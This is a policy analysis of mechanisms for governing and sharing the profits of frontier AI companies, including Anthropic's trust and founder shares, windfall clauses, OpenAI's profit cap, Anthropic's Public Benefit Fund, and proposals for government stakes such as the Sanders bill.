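In a draft filing obtained by Reuters, Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (reprinted in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, 2026). The founders had little stock relative to the size of the company, so without special votes they would have had a limited voice after the IPO (The Next Web, *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*). Anthropic will probably need that protection because it will have to ask public investors for patience for several years, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

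The founders' share also helps the trust resist a takeover. A buyer who wanted to disband Anthropic's safety teams would normally need shareholders to approve a merger, and the founders could vote it down. Without their share, the trust's directors would have to refuse the buyer while most shareholders were demanding the money.

This argument's weakness is that it depends on who the founders are and what they continue to want. Founders could use the same votes to protect a reckless strategy, and investors who objected could do little except sell. Mark Zuckerberg's control of Meta let him spend tens of billions of dollars on virtual reality while investors complained. A founder with enough votes can thus defy the market for years, but this helps AI safety only if the founder wants to spend the money on safety.

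Anthropic sought voting control for its seven co-founders under a plan similar to the one at the software company Palantir, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Founder control has become common. Jay Ritter counted 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, of which 15 had more than one class of stock. He also found that such technology companies beat comparable stocks, but this finding covers only their first three years.

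Research on longer periods and on managers' conduct is less favourable. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found that companies with two classes of stock tend to start with higher valuations than similar companies with one class, but lose this advantage as they age. Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in 2009 that the more insiders' share of the votes exceeds their share of the equity, the more chief executives are paid and the more likely acquisitions are to hurt shareholders. With their special share, the founders' share of the votes is already about five times their share of the equity, and this would rise to about 25 times after their gifts.

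The research is a good reason to expect founders to become less accountable over time. But in studies like these, a founder who gave up $5 billion to avoid helping terrorists would look much like one who wasted $5 billion on a bad acquisition.

### Reuters: a narrow veto that its guardians waived

The news agency Reuters has used a special share to protect its independence for more than forty years. In 1941, its newspaper owners adopted principles that included a promise that no single interest or faction would ever control the agency. When Reuters sold shares to the public in 1984, it gave one Founders Share to a separate company run by trustees. The rules barred any shareholder from owning 15% or more of Reuters, and the trustees could use the Founders Share to outvote all other shareholders if anyone tried to take control.

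This veto was much narrower than the power of Anthropic's trust. The trustees did not choose most of the board or decide which stories to publish. They had to watch for a change in ownership, which is easy to see, and they knew exactly what to prevent.

In 2007 the Canadian publisher Thomson offered to buy Reuters. The Thomson family's holding company would own about 53% of the combined business, far above the 15% limit. The trustees could have stopped the deal but allowed it. Their chairman, Pehr Gyllenhammar, argued that the principles would mean nothing if Reuters was too weak to survive on its own. The family promised to support the principles, and a new Founders Share in the merged company, Thomson Reuters, still protects the company from other buyers.

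The trustees therefore kept the share but gave up the ban on a controlling owner. They may well have been right, since a bankrupt Reuters would not have been independent either. Anthropic's managers could one day make the same argument to its trustees, saying that a cautious company will be useless if it falls too far behind. That claim would be harder to check than Reuters' finances, because it depends on what competitors will do.

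### Ben & Jerry's: an independent board without the business

Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's for $326 million in 2000. To win over the founders, it agreed that an independent board would look after the brand's social mission. Most of this board's members would choose their own successors, but Unilever would appoint the chief executive and control finances and operations.

For two decades this caused few serious public fights, probably because the brand's politics appealed to many of its customers. In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. In response, several American states withdrew close to $1 billion of pension money from Unilever, according to Fortune (2026). The law professor Jesse Fried called the board's setup "an ill-considered arrangement". He told Fortune that its members could do what they liked,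 however much it hurt Unilever, and that nobody could easily remove them.

In 2022 Unilever bypassed the Ben & Jerry's board by selling the brand's Israeli business to a local licensee, who kept selling the ice cream there. The board sued, but a judge refused to block the sale while the case continued, and the two sides settled. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of stopping it from speaking out about Gaza.

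Unilever spun off its ice-cream business as Magnum in December 2025. That month Magnum announced new rules for the independent board, including a nine-year limit on membership, and said that the board's chair, Anuradha Mittal, no longer qualified to serve. Fried had good reason to think the board's members were hard to remove under Unilever, but they proved less secure under Magnum.

The board had a contract it could enforce and members willing to fight for it, which many overseers lack. But Unilever owned the factories, the licences and the right to sell parts of the business. Anthropic's trust is in a stronger position because it elects most of the directors of the company that owns the models, rather than a separate board, though nobody has yet tested whether its trustees would be as willing to fight.

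### DeepMind: asking after the sale

DeepMind's founders wanted legal protection too, but they sold their company to Google in 2014 without securing it. Google promised an ethics board as part of the deal but never announced who was on it. The founders then spent years negotiating for more independence. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that they believed a single corporation should not control powerful AI, and that one idea was to turn DeepMind into a company limited by guarantee, a British legal structure that has no shareholders and is common among charities.

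Google ended the talks in 2021. It already owned all of DeepMind and had no legal reason to give anything up. DeepMind also depended on Google's money and computers. Its parent company waived £1.1 billion of its debt, according to DeepMind's 2019 accounts. The founders could have threatened to leave, as Altman's staff did two years later, but they would have had to leave their models behind and find another company to pay for new ones. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain.

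DeepMind asked for control rights after its buyer had bought them along with the company. Anthropic created its trust in 2023, before it had raised most of its money, so later investors bought stock knowing that the trust would elect most of the board. This timing helped the trust survive the sale of stock to the public. It does not protect the trust from the founders, who were there from the start and received a new share with strong rights in 2026.

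### The five questions

1. Who chooses the directors? The trust elects four and the founders' share normally decides the other three. One of the trust's choices needs an additional approval. The trustees choose their own successors, after notifying Anthropic's board.

2. Who can stop a release or a use? A majority of the board can, so the trust's four directors can do it if they all agree. The trustees themselves have no vote on a release. They can only pick different directors, which may take longer than the release does.

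3. Who can change the rules? The founders control ordinary shareholder votes, but they need the board to propose a charter amendment. On Mowshowitz's reading, they can overrule the trust if employees join them.

4. Who can enforce the rules in court? The company and certain long-standing stockholders can enforce the trust agreement, and shareholders with enough stock can sue over the directors' public-benefit duty. The people whom the trust is meant to protect have no general right to do either.

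5. Does the overseer have its own information and money? The trust must receive advance notice of some major actions. In the charter that loops examined, these included transferring a sufficiently capable model to somebody else. Its share pays no dividends, which keeps the trustees' judgment free of Anthropic's stock price but also means that the trust earns nothing from it to pay for its own experts.

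## Windfall clauses, profit caps and pledged shares

Windfall clauses, profit caps and pledged shares send money to the public or a charity without changing who holds the votes, whereas Anthropic's trust has votes but no claim on profits.

A windfall clause is a binding promise to give away a rising share of profits once they become extremely large. A profit cap limits what investors may earn and sends the excess to a stated purpose. Pledged shares are stakes in the company that an owner gives away or promises to give away. Whoever receives them gains when the share price rises, even if the company has yet to make a profit.

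| | Windfall clause | Profit cap | Pledged shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| When money moves | When yearly profit passes a set share of world output | When an investor has earned a set multiple | When the recipient sells shares or collects dividends |
| Who gives it up | All shareholders of the company that signs | Investors who have reached their limit | The company's shareholders, or founders and staff |
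| Use by frontier developers | No known signatory | OpenAI, 2019 to 2025 | Anthropic |

### How a windfall clause works

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies sign such a clause while huge profits are still a remote possibility. Promising a large share has little expected cost at that stage, but would look expensive to a company that expects to be rich soon.

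The amount owed rises in brackets, like an income tax. The brackets are based on the company's profit as a share of gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), so the dollar thresholds grow with the economy. The table applies the proposal's illustrative brackets to current world output of roughly $120 trillion.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of the profit in this bracket that the company gives away |
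|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | None |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above 10% | Above $12 trillion | 50% |

The chipmaker Nvidia has already reached the lowest bracket in which a signatory would owe money. It earned $65.3 billion in one quarter (Xinhua, *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth*, 2026). Four such quarters would total $261 billion, about 0.22% of world output. If it were a signatory, Nvidia would owe 1% of the $141 billion above the threshold, or $1.4 billion.

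A company can earn that much without transformative AI. The oil producer Saudi Aramco earned about $161 billion in 2022, roughly 0.16% of world output at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted small payments to begin early, so that signatories could show they meant to pay and everyone could see whether the clause worked. Large payments start with the 20% bracket, which applies to profit above $1.2 trillion, more than four times Nvidia's current rate of profit. A company that earned $2 trillion would owe $10.8 billion for the 1% bracket and $160 billion for the 20% bracket, a total of 8.5% of its profit.

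The largest AI profits so far have gone to a chip supplier, so a clause that only developers sign would miss them. Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). At that rate, it would owe nothing even if it had no costs. But its revenue a year earlier was $1.2 billion, so it may not stay far below the threshold for long.

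A developer can also stay below the threshold by spending its income on growth. Zinner reports that $70.7 billion of Anthropic's contractual commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, falls due in the year after September 2026. Renting computers generally reduces profit immediately, so a developer could become extremely powerful while owing nothing under the clause.

### Why a company might sign

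Money from a windfall clause could retrain or support people who lose their jobs to AI, reduce inequality and make political upheaval less likely. *Democratising AI* (2023) lists the clause among several ways to spread AI profits and presents it as a "middle-ground approach" in case taxes fail to capture enough of a monopolist's profits.

Signing lets a company show staff, customers and governments that it is serious about benefiting humanity. O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that promising early costs the company little. In their example, a company has a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year from 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. If it did, it would owe $488 billion a year, which they assume continues forever. They put the present cost at $649 million, after discounting at 10% a year and allowing for the 1% chance. For comparison, Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor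 of 2015, gave $414 million in the same dollars. The standard formula gives a cost closer to $1 billion on these assumptions, but a large company could afford either sum.

The legal argument for the clause also rests on its low expected cost. American courts judge a board's decision by what the directors could know when they made it, and usually accept gifts that might plausibly help the company. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options. Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg a large block of options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. He eventually made more than $5.3 billion from them before tax. That would have been absurd pay for running a company of that size, but the options were worth far less when the board granted them.

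This argument weakens as the profits get closer. Suppose a developer has a 5% chance of earning $2 trillion a year, starting in ten years. With the same discount rate and today's world output, its promise would cost about $36 billion, which an ordinary board would struggle to defend as good public relations. A public-benefit corporation has more freedom because its directors must weigh the public interest. Still, the leading developers have probably missed the cheapest time to sign.

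### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Someone who invested $10 million could earn up to $1 billion, and any returns above that would go to OpenAI's nonprofit.

An investor who earns 20% a year for 25 years gets about a hundredfold return. OpenAI's cap at that level therefore mattered only if the company became one of the best investments in history. Its founders had that outcome in mind because they thought advanced AI might create more wealth than any earlier technology.

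OpenAI expected to offer later investors lower multiples because they were taking less risk. Fortune reported in 2023 that Microsoft's profit on its $13 billion commitment would be capped at about $92 billion, roughly seven times that amount. But the later terms also let the caps rise by 20% a year from 2025, according to The Economist. A $10 billion cap that grows at this rate reaches $62 billion after ten years and about $950 billion after 25. Such a cap might still limit investors' returns from a sudden windfall, but investors in a company that grew steadily might never reach it.

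Investors then pressed OpenAI to remove the cap. When OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, the new investors could ask for their money back if it did not restructure within two years. The October 2025 recapitalization replaced the capped claims with ordinary stock. OpenAI had never earned enough for the cap to take effect, so the nonprofit's only gain from the cap was the stock it received for giving up its claim to profits above it.

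### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it would instead commit 5% of its stock to a new Public Benefit Fund, which might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effects on workers as an example of what the fund could address, and rules out using the shares for lobbying or political giving.

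The fund's 846.8 million shares were worth about $74 billion on November 23, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). They are Class N stock, which has no general vote. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), Class N shares generally convert to voting Class A shares when the holder sells or transfers them to an unaffiliated party. A charity that received some of the fund's shares could therefore vote them, but the founders could still outvote it with their special share.

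The fund is a limited liability company wholly owned by Anthropic, not an independent charity. Anthropic says it chose this form so that it could switch between different kinds of giving. Anthropic's board decides what the fund pays out and to whom until it approves a governance structure for the fund, according to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the October prospectus. When Anthropic announced the plan, it had not disclosed who would oversee the fund, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). Five weeks later, there was still no timetable for payments.

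Because Anthropic fully owns the fund, any dividend on the fund's shares would go from the company to its own subsidiary. According to the prospectus, the shares don't count as outstanding for accounting purposes while the subsidiary holds them. Other shareholders therefore give up very little until the fund passes the shares, or the money from selling them, to somebody outside Anthropic.

### How large the fund could become

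Anthropic's board can add up to 2% of the company to the fund at each of a series of milestones, announced as every 50% increase in value "above a set baseline". This condition can be read in two ways, which give very different results if the share price rises tenfold, from the $83 offering price to $830.

If each step is half of the original price, or $41.50, the milestones come at $124.50, $166, $207.50 and so on, with the eighteenth at $830. Together, these eighteen could add 36% of the company to the original 5%, for a total of 41%.

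Now suppose each milestone is 50% above the previous one. The milestones are $124.50, $186.75, $280.13, $420.19 and $630.28, and the next, $945.42, has not been reached. These five milestones could add 10%, for a total of 15%.

The prospectus supports the 15% reading. Token Runner quotes it as allowing new shares each time the price rises 50% "above the prior share price milestone", beginning with the offering price. After a tenfold rise, Anthropic would be worth about $15 trillion, and the two readings would differ by nearly $4 trillion. Even 15% is slightly too high, because each new batch also increases the total number of shares. The fund would end up with about 14%, or less if Anthropic also issued shares to others.

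The stock must close above the price milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its average over the last ten days must also be above it. Even if it meets both conditions, the board may add less than 2%, or nothing.

### What the founders and staff have pledged

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. Most of that comes from earlier commitments by its founders and staff. About half of the employees take part in a donation programme, in which the company matches shares pledged by longer-serving staff three to one and those pledged by newer staff one to one. TechCrunch, cited by Canelakes, estimated that the staff's pledges, the company's match and the Public Benefit Fund were together worth $156 billion at $95 a share. All of this is in stock, and its value had fallen to about $144 billion by November 23.

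Staff can put their gifts into donor-advised funds, which are charitable accounts that do not have to pay out anything in a given year. Charities may therefore wait a long time for the money.

The seven founders have each pledged 80% of their personal equity, worth $112 billion in total at the offering price. Dario Amodei has said he worries about "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". The prospectus describes the pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided how much they will give, when, or to whom, and a lockup prevents them from selling some of their shares for up to a year after the offering.

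### How the promises can fail

A promise to give money away is enforceable only if somebody can sue over it. A company that merely announces a future gift may owe nothing under American contract law, because the recipient gave nothing in return. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that a windfall clause would need meaningful monitoring and enforcement. A company could sign the clause with an independent charity that has the right to inspect its accounts and enough money for a long lawsuit. To enforce the clause, the charity would still have to sue what might by then be the richest company in the world. Shares are safer once a charity holds them in its own name, because it doesn't have to sue for what it already owns. The shares in Anthropic's fund do not yet have this protection.

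Profits are also easy to move. Suppose Northmere, the hypothetical developer, signs a clause with the illustrative brackets and earns $2.4 trillion. It would owe $251 billion, but if it split into two companies that each earned $1.2 trillion, they would owe only $21.6 billion in total. It could also shift profits by paying a very large licence fee to an affiliate that had not signed. A well-drafted clause would count the whole group's profits and bind any successor, though governments have spent decades trying to write tax rules that do this, with mixed success. Pledged shares are less vulnerable to these manoeuvres. A charity with 5% of Northmere would normally get 5% of both companies after a split, and other shareholders would have their own reasons to sue if insiders moved profits elsewhere.

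The greater danger is that the promise will be weakened before the company has to pay anything. While huge profits are remote, nobody gains much from weakening it. As those profits get closer, investors have more to gain and the company may still need their money, as happened with OpenAI's cap. One remedy is to require the consent of whoever would lose from a change. But OpenAI dropped its cap even though the nonprofit that stood to lose controlled the company and two attorneys general were reviewing the deal.

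Even if a company keeps its promise, its board may still choose who benefits. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation might be better overall, but reply that a windfall clause needs only a company's agreement, not a political majority, and can pay people in other countries, which national taxes rarely do. The payments could also shrink if taxes rose. They want those who distribute the money to be accountable and legitimate, but they also want developers to feel comfortable signing. Those aims can conflict, because developers may be most comfortable with the recipients least likely to criticize them. A distributing body that includes people from outside the industry, or equal payments to everyone in a country, would leave the company less room to reward its friends.

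### The oil windfall tax of 1980

In 1980, the United States tried to capture a windfall from oil by formula. Oil prices had more than doubled after the Iranian revolution, and the federal government was lifting its controls on domestic prices, so Congress expected American producers to make large profits that they had done little to earn. The Crude Oil Windfall Profit Tax was a tax on the price of oil rather than on profits. Producers paid up to 70% of the difference between a barrel's selling price and a base price that rose with inflation.

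Forecasters expected the tax to raise about $393 billion by the end of the decade because they assumed oil would keep getting more expensive. The Congressional Research Service later put the actual total at about $80 billion. The net gain was roughly half of that, because oil companies could deduct the tax from their taxable income. Oil prices slid in the early 1980s and collapsed in 1986. By then the tax was raising almost nothing, and Congress repealed it in 1988.

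The shortfall was so large partly because the tax applied only to the part of the price above a threshold. If a barrel with a base price of $15 sells for $35, a 70% tax on the $20 difference brings in $14. If it sells for $20, the same tax brings in $3.50, so a 43% drop in price cuts revenue by 75%.

Payments under a windfall clause would fluctuate in the same way. If a signatory's profit fell from $2 trillion to $1.4 trillion, its obligation would fall from $171 billion to $51 billion. A charity that had promised yearly payments to displaced workers would need large reserves to get through such a drop.

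The oil tax also fell on American producers but not on imports. The Congressional Research Service estimated that it reduced domestic production by between 1% and 8%. A windfall clause that binds only some developers would put them at a similar, though probably smaller, disadvantage, because they would owe a share of profit rather than a charge on every sale. The comparison is imperfect because oil is a commodity with a world price and nobody knows how AI profits will develop. But the oil tax was compulsory and still raised only about a fifth of what forecasters expected, so forecasts of what a voluntary clause will raise deserve little trust.

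### Would sharing the money slow the race?

None of these arrangements gives its recipients a say in model releases. They might still affect safety indirectly, because a company that keeps less of a large profit has less reason to take risks to earn it.

A windfall clause only slightly reduces a company's incentive to skip safety tests for profit. Suppose Northmere could raise its chance of earning $2 trillion a year from 40% to 50% by skipping some tests. Without a clause, the shortcut is worth $200 billion a year on average. Under the illustrative brackets, Northmere keeps about $1.83 trillion of the $2 trillion, so the shortcut is worth $183 billion. The clause changes the decision only if the directors think skipping the tests would cost Northmere between $183 billion and $200 billion a year. O'Keefe and colleagues designed it that way because they wanted signatories always to have a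 reason to earn more, and to stay competitive with companies that had not signed.

A profit cap could do more, because an investor whose returns have reached the limit gains nothing from further risk. That investor should prefer a safe plan that keeps the company there to a reckless one that might multiply its profits or ruin it. Below the limit, however, investors still want the company to grow quickly, and OpenAI's cap was so high that hardly any of them could expect to reach it soon. The cap was in force in 2022, when OpenAI's release of ChatGPT set off much of the present competition. Nobody can know whether OpenAI would have moved even faster without it.

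Pledges have a less predictable effect. After giving away 80% of their stock, Anthropic's founders would each still have about $4 billion at the offering price. A founder who cares deeply about what the donations could achieve may want a higher share price just as much as someone who plans to keep everything does. Charities that hope for grants from the Public Benefit Fund may want one too, because the fund receives more shares only if the price rises.

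The argument is more promising when applied to competition between countries. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that governments might compete less bitterly over AI if their citizens shared in the profits regardless of where companies earned them. Sharing profits could help where governments mainly want the money, but it will not reassure a government that fears a rival's weapons.

### The five questions

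1. Who chooses the directors? The same people as before. A windfall clause or profit cap gives its recipients no votes, and Anthropic's fund holds stock without a general vote.

2. Who can stop a release or a use? Nobody gains this power by receiving the money. OpenAI's nonprofit could restrain the company while the cap was in force, but only because it also controlled the management.

3. Who can change the rules? The parties to a windfall clause or profit cap can usually agree to change it. Anthropic's board decides whether its fund gets more shares and what happens to those it has, and the founders can withdraw their pledges.

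4. Who can enforce the rules in court? The other party to the contract, if there is one. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have a right to demand payments from its fund. Shareholders could sue if the company misled them about it, but they have little reason to want the company to give away more.

5. Does the overseer have its own information and money? A windfall clause pays nothing until the windfall arrives, so a recipient needs other money to check the accounts before then. Anthropic's fund has shares worth tens of billions of dollars but, so far, no overseer apart from Anthropic's own board.

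## Proposals for public shareholdings in AI companies

Anthropic still decides what its Public Benefit Fund gives away. A public shareholding would take such choices away from the company by putting some of its stock in a fund or account that the government sets up. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, OpenAI's Sam Altman and President Donald Trump all spoke in favor of very different versions of the idea.

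| | Sanders's bill | Altman's plan | Trump's idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the public gets the shares | A compulsory tax, paid in new stock | Donations | Voluntary deals |
| Size of the stake | 50% | 5% | Not settled |
| Votes | Yes, cast by a seven-member commission | Not settled | Not settled |
| Companies | Those with over $200 million a year from AI models, data centres, chips or robots | Leading American developers | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI named |
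| Income | Payments to everyone and public services | Payments to citizens | Household dividends or children's accounts discussed |
| December 2026 | Not passed | No known agreement | No known agreement |

### The Sanders bill

Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the U.S. Senate on June 18. The bill would require each covered company to issue new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of every class. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million, halving every existing holder's percentage. If the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to issue the same number to the Treasury, so the public's half could not shrink.

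The bill covers many companies besides frontier developers. It applies to developers of any model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations, a threshold GPT-4 probably passed in 2023. It also applies to makers of AI chips and owners of large data centres, so Nvidia would have to give up half its stock. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part, so Alphabet would have to separate Google DeepMind from its advertising business. An AI company also could not share a director with any organization that isn't an AI company. Read literally, this rule would end the overlap between OpenAI's two boards.

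A new Independent Commission for Democratic AI would cast the votes. The president would appoint its seven members, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could own a stake in a covered company. The commission would elect as many directors as its shares allowed. Those directors could put worker welfare or public safety ahead of the company's finances, and nobody could sue them for it. They would have more freedom than the directors of a public-benefit corporation, who have to balance such interests against the company's finances.

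The bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates their competitive conduct. This clause could badly weaken the bill as a safety measure. The commission could press one developer to delay a dangerous model, but if it pressed two rivals to delay together, either might argue that the commission had broken the law. If only one company delays, the other may just take over the market.

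Sen. Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5% a year could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion, but the source of the cash is unclear. Under the bill, payments must not require the fund to sell its shares, and frontier developers spend heavily on growth rather than paying large dividends. Unless dividends rose, either the fund would have to choose to sell shares or Congress would have to find the money elsewhere.

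The office also says that the companies, not the government, would bear the losses if their value fell. The government would have paid nothing in, so it would have no investment to lose. But the fund would bear half of any fall in the companies' value, and the yearly payments would shrink as a result.

Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. If it hasn't passed when that Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

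### What OpenAI, Trump and Amodei want

OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in an April policy paper. According to The Decoder, the fund would invest in AI companies and the wider economy and give every citizen a stake in the growth. On its page *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls the paper's ideas "intentionally early and exploratory".

Citing the Financial Times, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* reported that Altman took a Alaska-style proposal to Washington. He suggested that every leading American developer give 5% of its equity to a fund modelled on Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth. OpenAI's contribution would have been worth $42.6 billion at its March valuation. That is about $125 per American, which would provide roughly $6 a year at a 5% payout.

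Nobody has settled whether these shares would carry voting rights. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) notes that a government stake might require changes to the OpenAI Foundation's control rights. Non-voting shares would largely avoid that problem, because the Foundation could keep appointing all the directors. The article named Anthropic, Google and Meta as possible contributors, but none had publicly agreed.

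Trump said in June that a stake "almost becomes a partnership with the American public", as quoted in Axios' *Trump* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favoured putting the shares in Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that Congress created in 2025, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a kind of sovereign wealth fund, according to Semafor's *Trump officials discussed structuring government equity stakes in AI companies*. Executives at Microsoft and Meta were unenthusiastic about the idea. By October Trump had still not committed to a stake, telling TIME "I might. Maybe I could do that" in an interview described by Stan (2026) in *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*.

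Dario Amodei has written that taxes on AI companies could fund a universal basic income, Quartz (2026) reports. Such a tax would give the public money but no shares or votes. Anthropic has also supported giving people capital accounts, with priority for those whose jobs are exposed to AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Sanders's bill lists Anthropic among the supporters of a sovereign wealth fund, but a fund that buys shares on the market is very different from one that takes half of a company's shares.

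### What 5% and 50% could decide

Northmere, the hypothetical developer, has a trust whose single special share elects all five directors. Suppose a public fund owns 5% of Northmere in non-voting stock, and the directors are deciding whether to launch a model that would add $4 billion to profits. The fund has no say in the decision, but its share of those profits would be $200 million, or about 60 cents per American.

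If the fund instead held half of the company in ordinary voting shares and the trust kept its special share, the fund's share of that $4 billion would be $2 billion, and the fund could vote on matters such as a merger. It still could not stop a launch, because the trust would pick every director.

Sanders's bill deals with this by giving the fund half of every class of shares. Northmere would have to issue a second special share, so that the fund and the trust held one each. If they disagreed about a new director, neither could elect its candidate. Under Delaware law, directors normally stay until someone elects a successor, so the five directors the trust had chosen would remain. The fund could stop the trust from replacing them with reckless people, but it couldn't install anyone more cautious.

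Anthropic's charter would produce a similar tie. Half of the Class A stock would give the fund 24.95% of the general vote, so the founders, with 50.1%, could always outvote it. If the fund also received a second founders' share, and the two founders' shares split the 50.1% equally, the fund would have exactly 50%. The fund would also hold half of the trust's power to elect four directors.

Giving the public fund half the votes would matter much more in a company where one person holds most of the voting stock. Elon Musk has about 84% of the votes at SpaceX. If SpaceX's AI business were separated and kept the same shareholders, Musk would have 42% of the votes, other investors 8% and the fund 50%. Musk could at most tie with the fund, and only if every other investor backed him.

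### Stakes that governments already hold

The American government already owns about a tenth of Intel, the chipmaker, and is its largest shareholder. In August 2025 it paid about $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, or $20.47 each, using money that Congress had set aside for grants to chipmakers and for secure military chips. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, Axios reported, though chip stocks in general had also risen.

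The government has very little say at Intel. It has no board seat, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories, which discourages such a sale but doesn't forbid it. The government even gave up some leverage to get the stock. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) notes that the deal scrapped profit-sharing and repayment conditions on an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

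At US Steel the government took the opposite approach. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in June 2025, the government received a golden share, a special share held by a state, which has no claim on profits. The government can appoint one director, and the company needs its consent to:

- move its headquarters from Pittsburgh or its legal home abroad
- change its name
- cut or delay the investment that Nippon promised
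- move production or jobs out of the United States
- close or idle plants before agreed dates, apart from some temporary stoppages
- make certain acquisitions or changes to where it buys raw materials.

Trump holds these powers personally while he is president. They then pass to the Treasury and Commerce departments. In September 2025 US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but dropped the plan after Lutnick warned that Trump would use the share, The Wall Street Journal reported.

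A golden share in an AI developer, like the one in US Steel, could let the government veto the release of a dangerous model without receiving any of the company's profits. This veto would be harder to use than the one at US Steel, because anyone can see whether a steel plant is open, but officials would have to judge what a model might do before it was released. They could also use the veto for political ends, as a president could with a US Steel plant in a swing state.

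Foreign states have bought stakes in AI developers as ordinary investors, but none of these stakes is close to a controlling one. Abu Dhabi's MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Singapore's GIC co-led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026, and Qatar's state fund has invested in both Anthropic and xAI. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's state fund, put $3 billion into xAI shortly before SpaceX took it over.

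In China, even a small state shareholding can carry real power. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1% of a main subsidiary of ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops AI models, and gained one of the subsidiary's three board seats. The Chinese government's investments in AI companies often come with decision-making rights, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026).

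### Did the public create the value?

Sanders argues in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies* that AI is built on humanity's collective knowledge, so humanity should share in the wealth. It is hard to dispute that models were trained on the writing, art and code of millions of people, most of whom were never paid. The argument also depends on the premises that this contribution gives people a claim on the companies' profits and that giving the public half the stock is the right way to settle that claim.

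The argument that the public is owed a stake because its data helped train AI models doesn't explain why that stake should be 50% rather than 5% or 80%, since chips, engineers and investors' money also created the value. It also doesn't justify the bill's choice of who benefits or which companies are covered. Much of the training data came from people in other countries, who would get nothing, and a covered company that makes network equipment for data centres may not have trained a model on anybody's books.

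Even if the moral claim is good, the bill would still have to be constitutional. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the Congressional Research Service expects that companies or their shareholders might challenge the bill. Its defenders would say that it imposes a tax, which courts rarely treat as a taking. Challengers would answer that no ordinary tax gives the government half the votes in a company. They could cite a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court ruled that a federal programme requiring raisin growers to hand over part of their crop was a taking, and that growers who had refused did not have to pay the fine.

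They could also argue that this is really a tax on owning property. The Constitution requires such taxes to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill's drafters label it an excise tax on AI activity, probably to avoid that rule. A donation would avoid most of these problems, though Axios reported that even a voluntary deal would probably need an act of Congress.

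### Shares or taxes?

The economic case for shares is stronger. A developer that spends everything on computing may report no taxable profit while its value rises by hundreds of billions of dollars. Its investors owe tax on their gains only when they sell, and their heirs may escape tax on those gains. A public fund that owned shares would gain as soon as their price rose.

If the share price rose, the fund would still have to wait for dividends or sell shares to get money it could spend, and selling would reduce its votes. Taxes also work better than this argument suggests once a company makes profits. If Northmere earned $10 billion before tax, the 21% federal corporate tax would take $2.1 billion. A 5% stake in the remaining $7.9 billion would bring in at most $395 million, which is what the government would gain by raising the tax rate to about 25%. Congress could raise the rate without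 the government owning any shares, and the higher rate could apply to companies that never volunteered. The AI governance adviser Kevin Bankston wrote "JUST. TAX. THEM." on X in reply to OpenAI's idea.

Shares have an advantage if AI companies become enormously valuable long before they pay much tax, or if they move their profits abroad. This is a reason for the public to own some stock, but it applies equally to non-voting stock.

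### Would a public owner demand safety?

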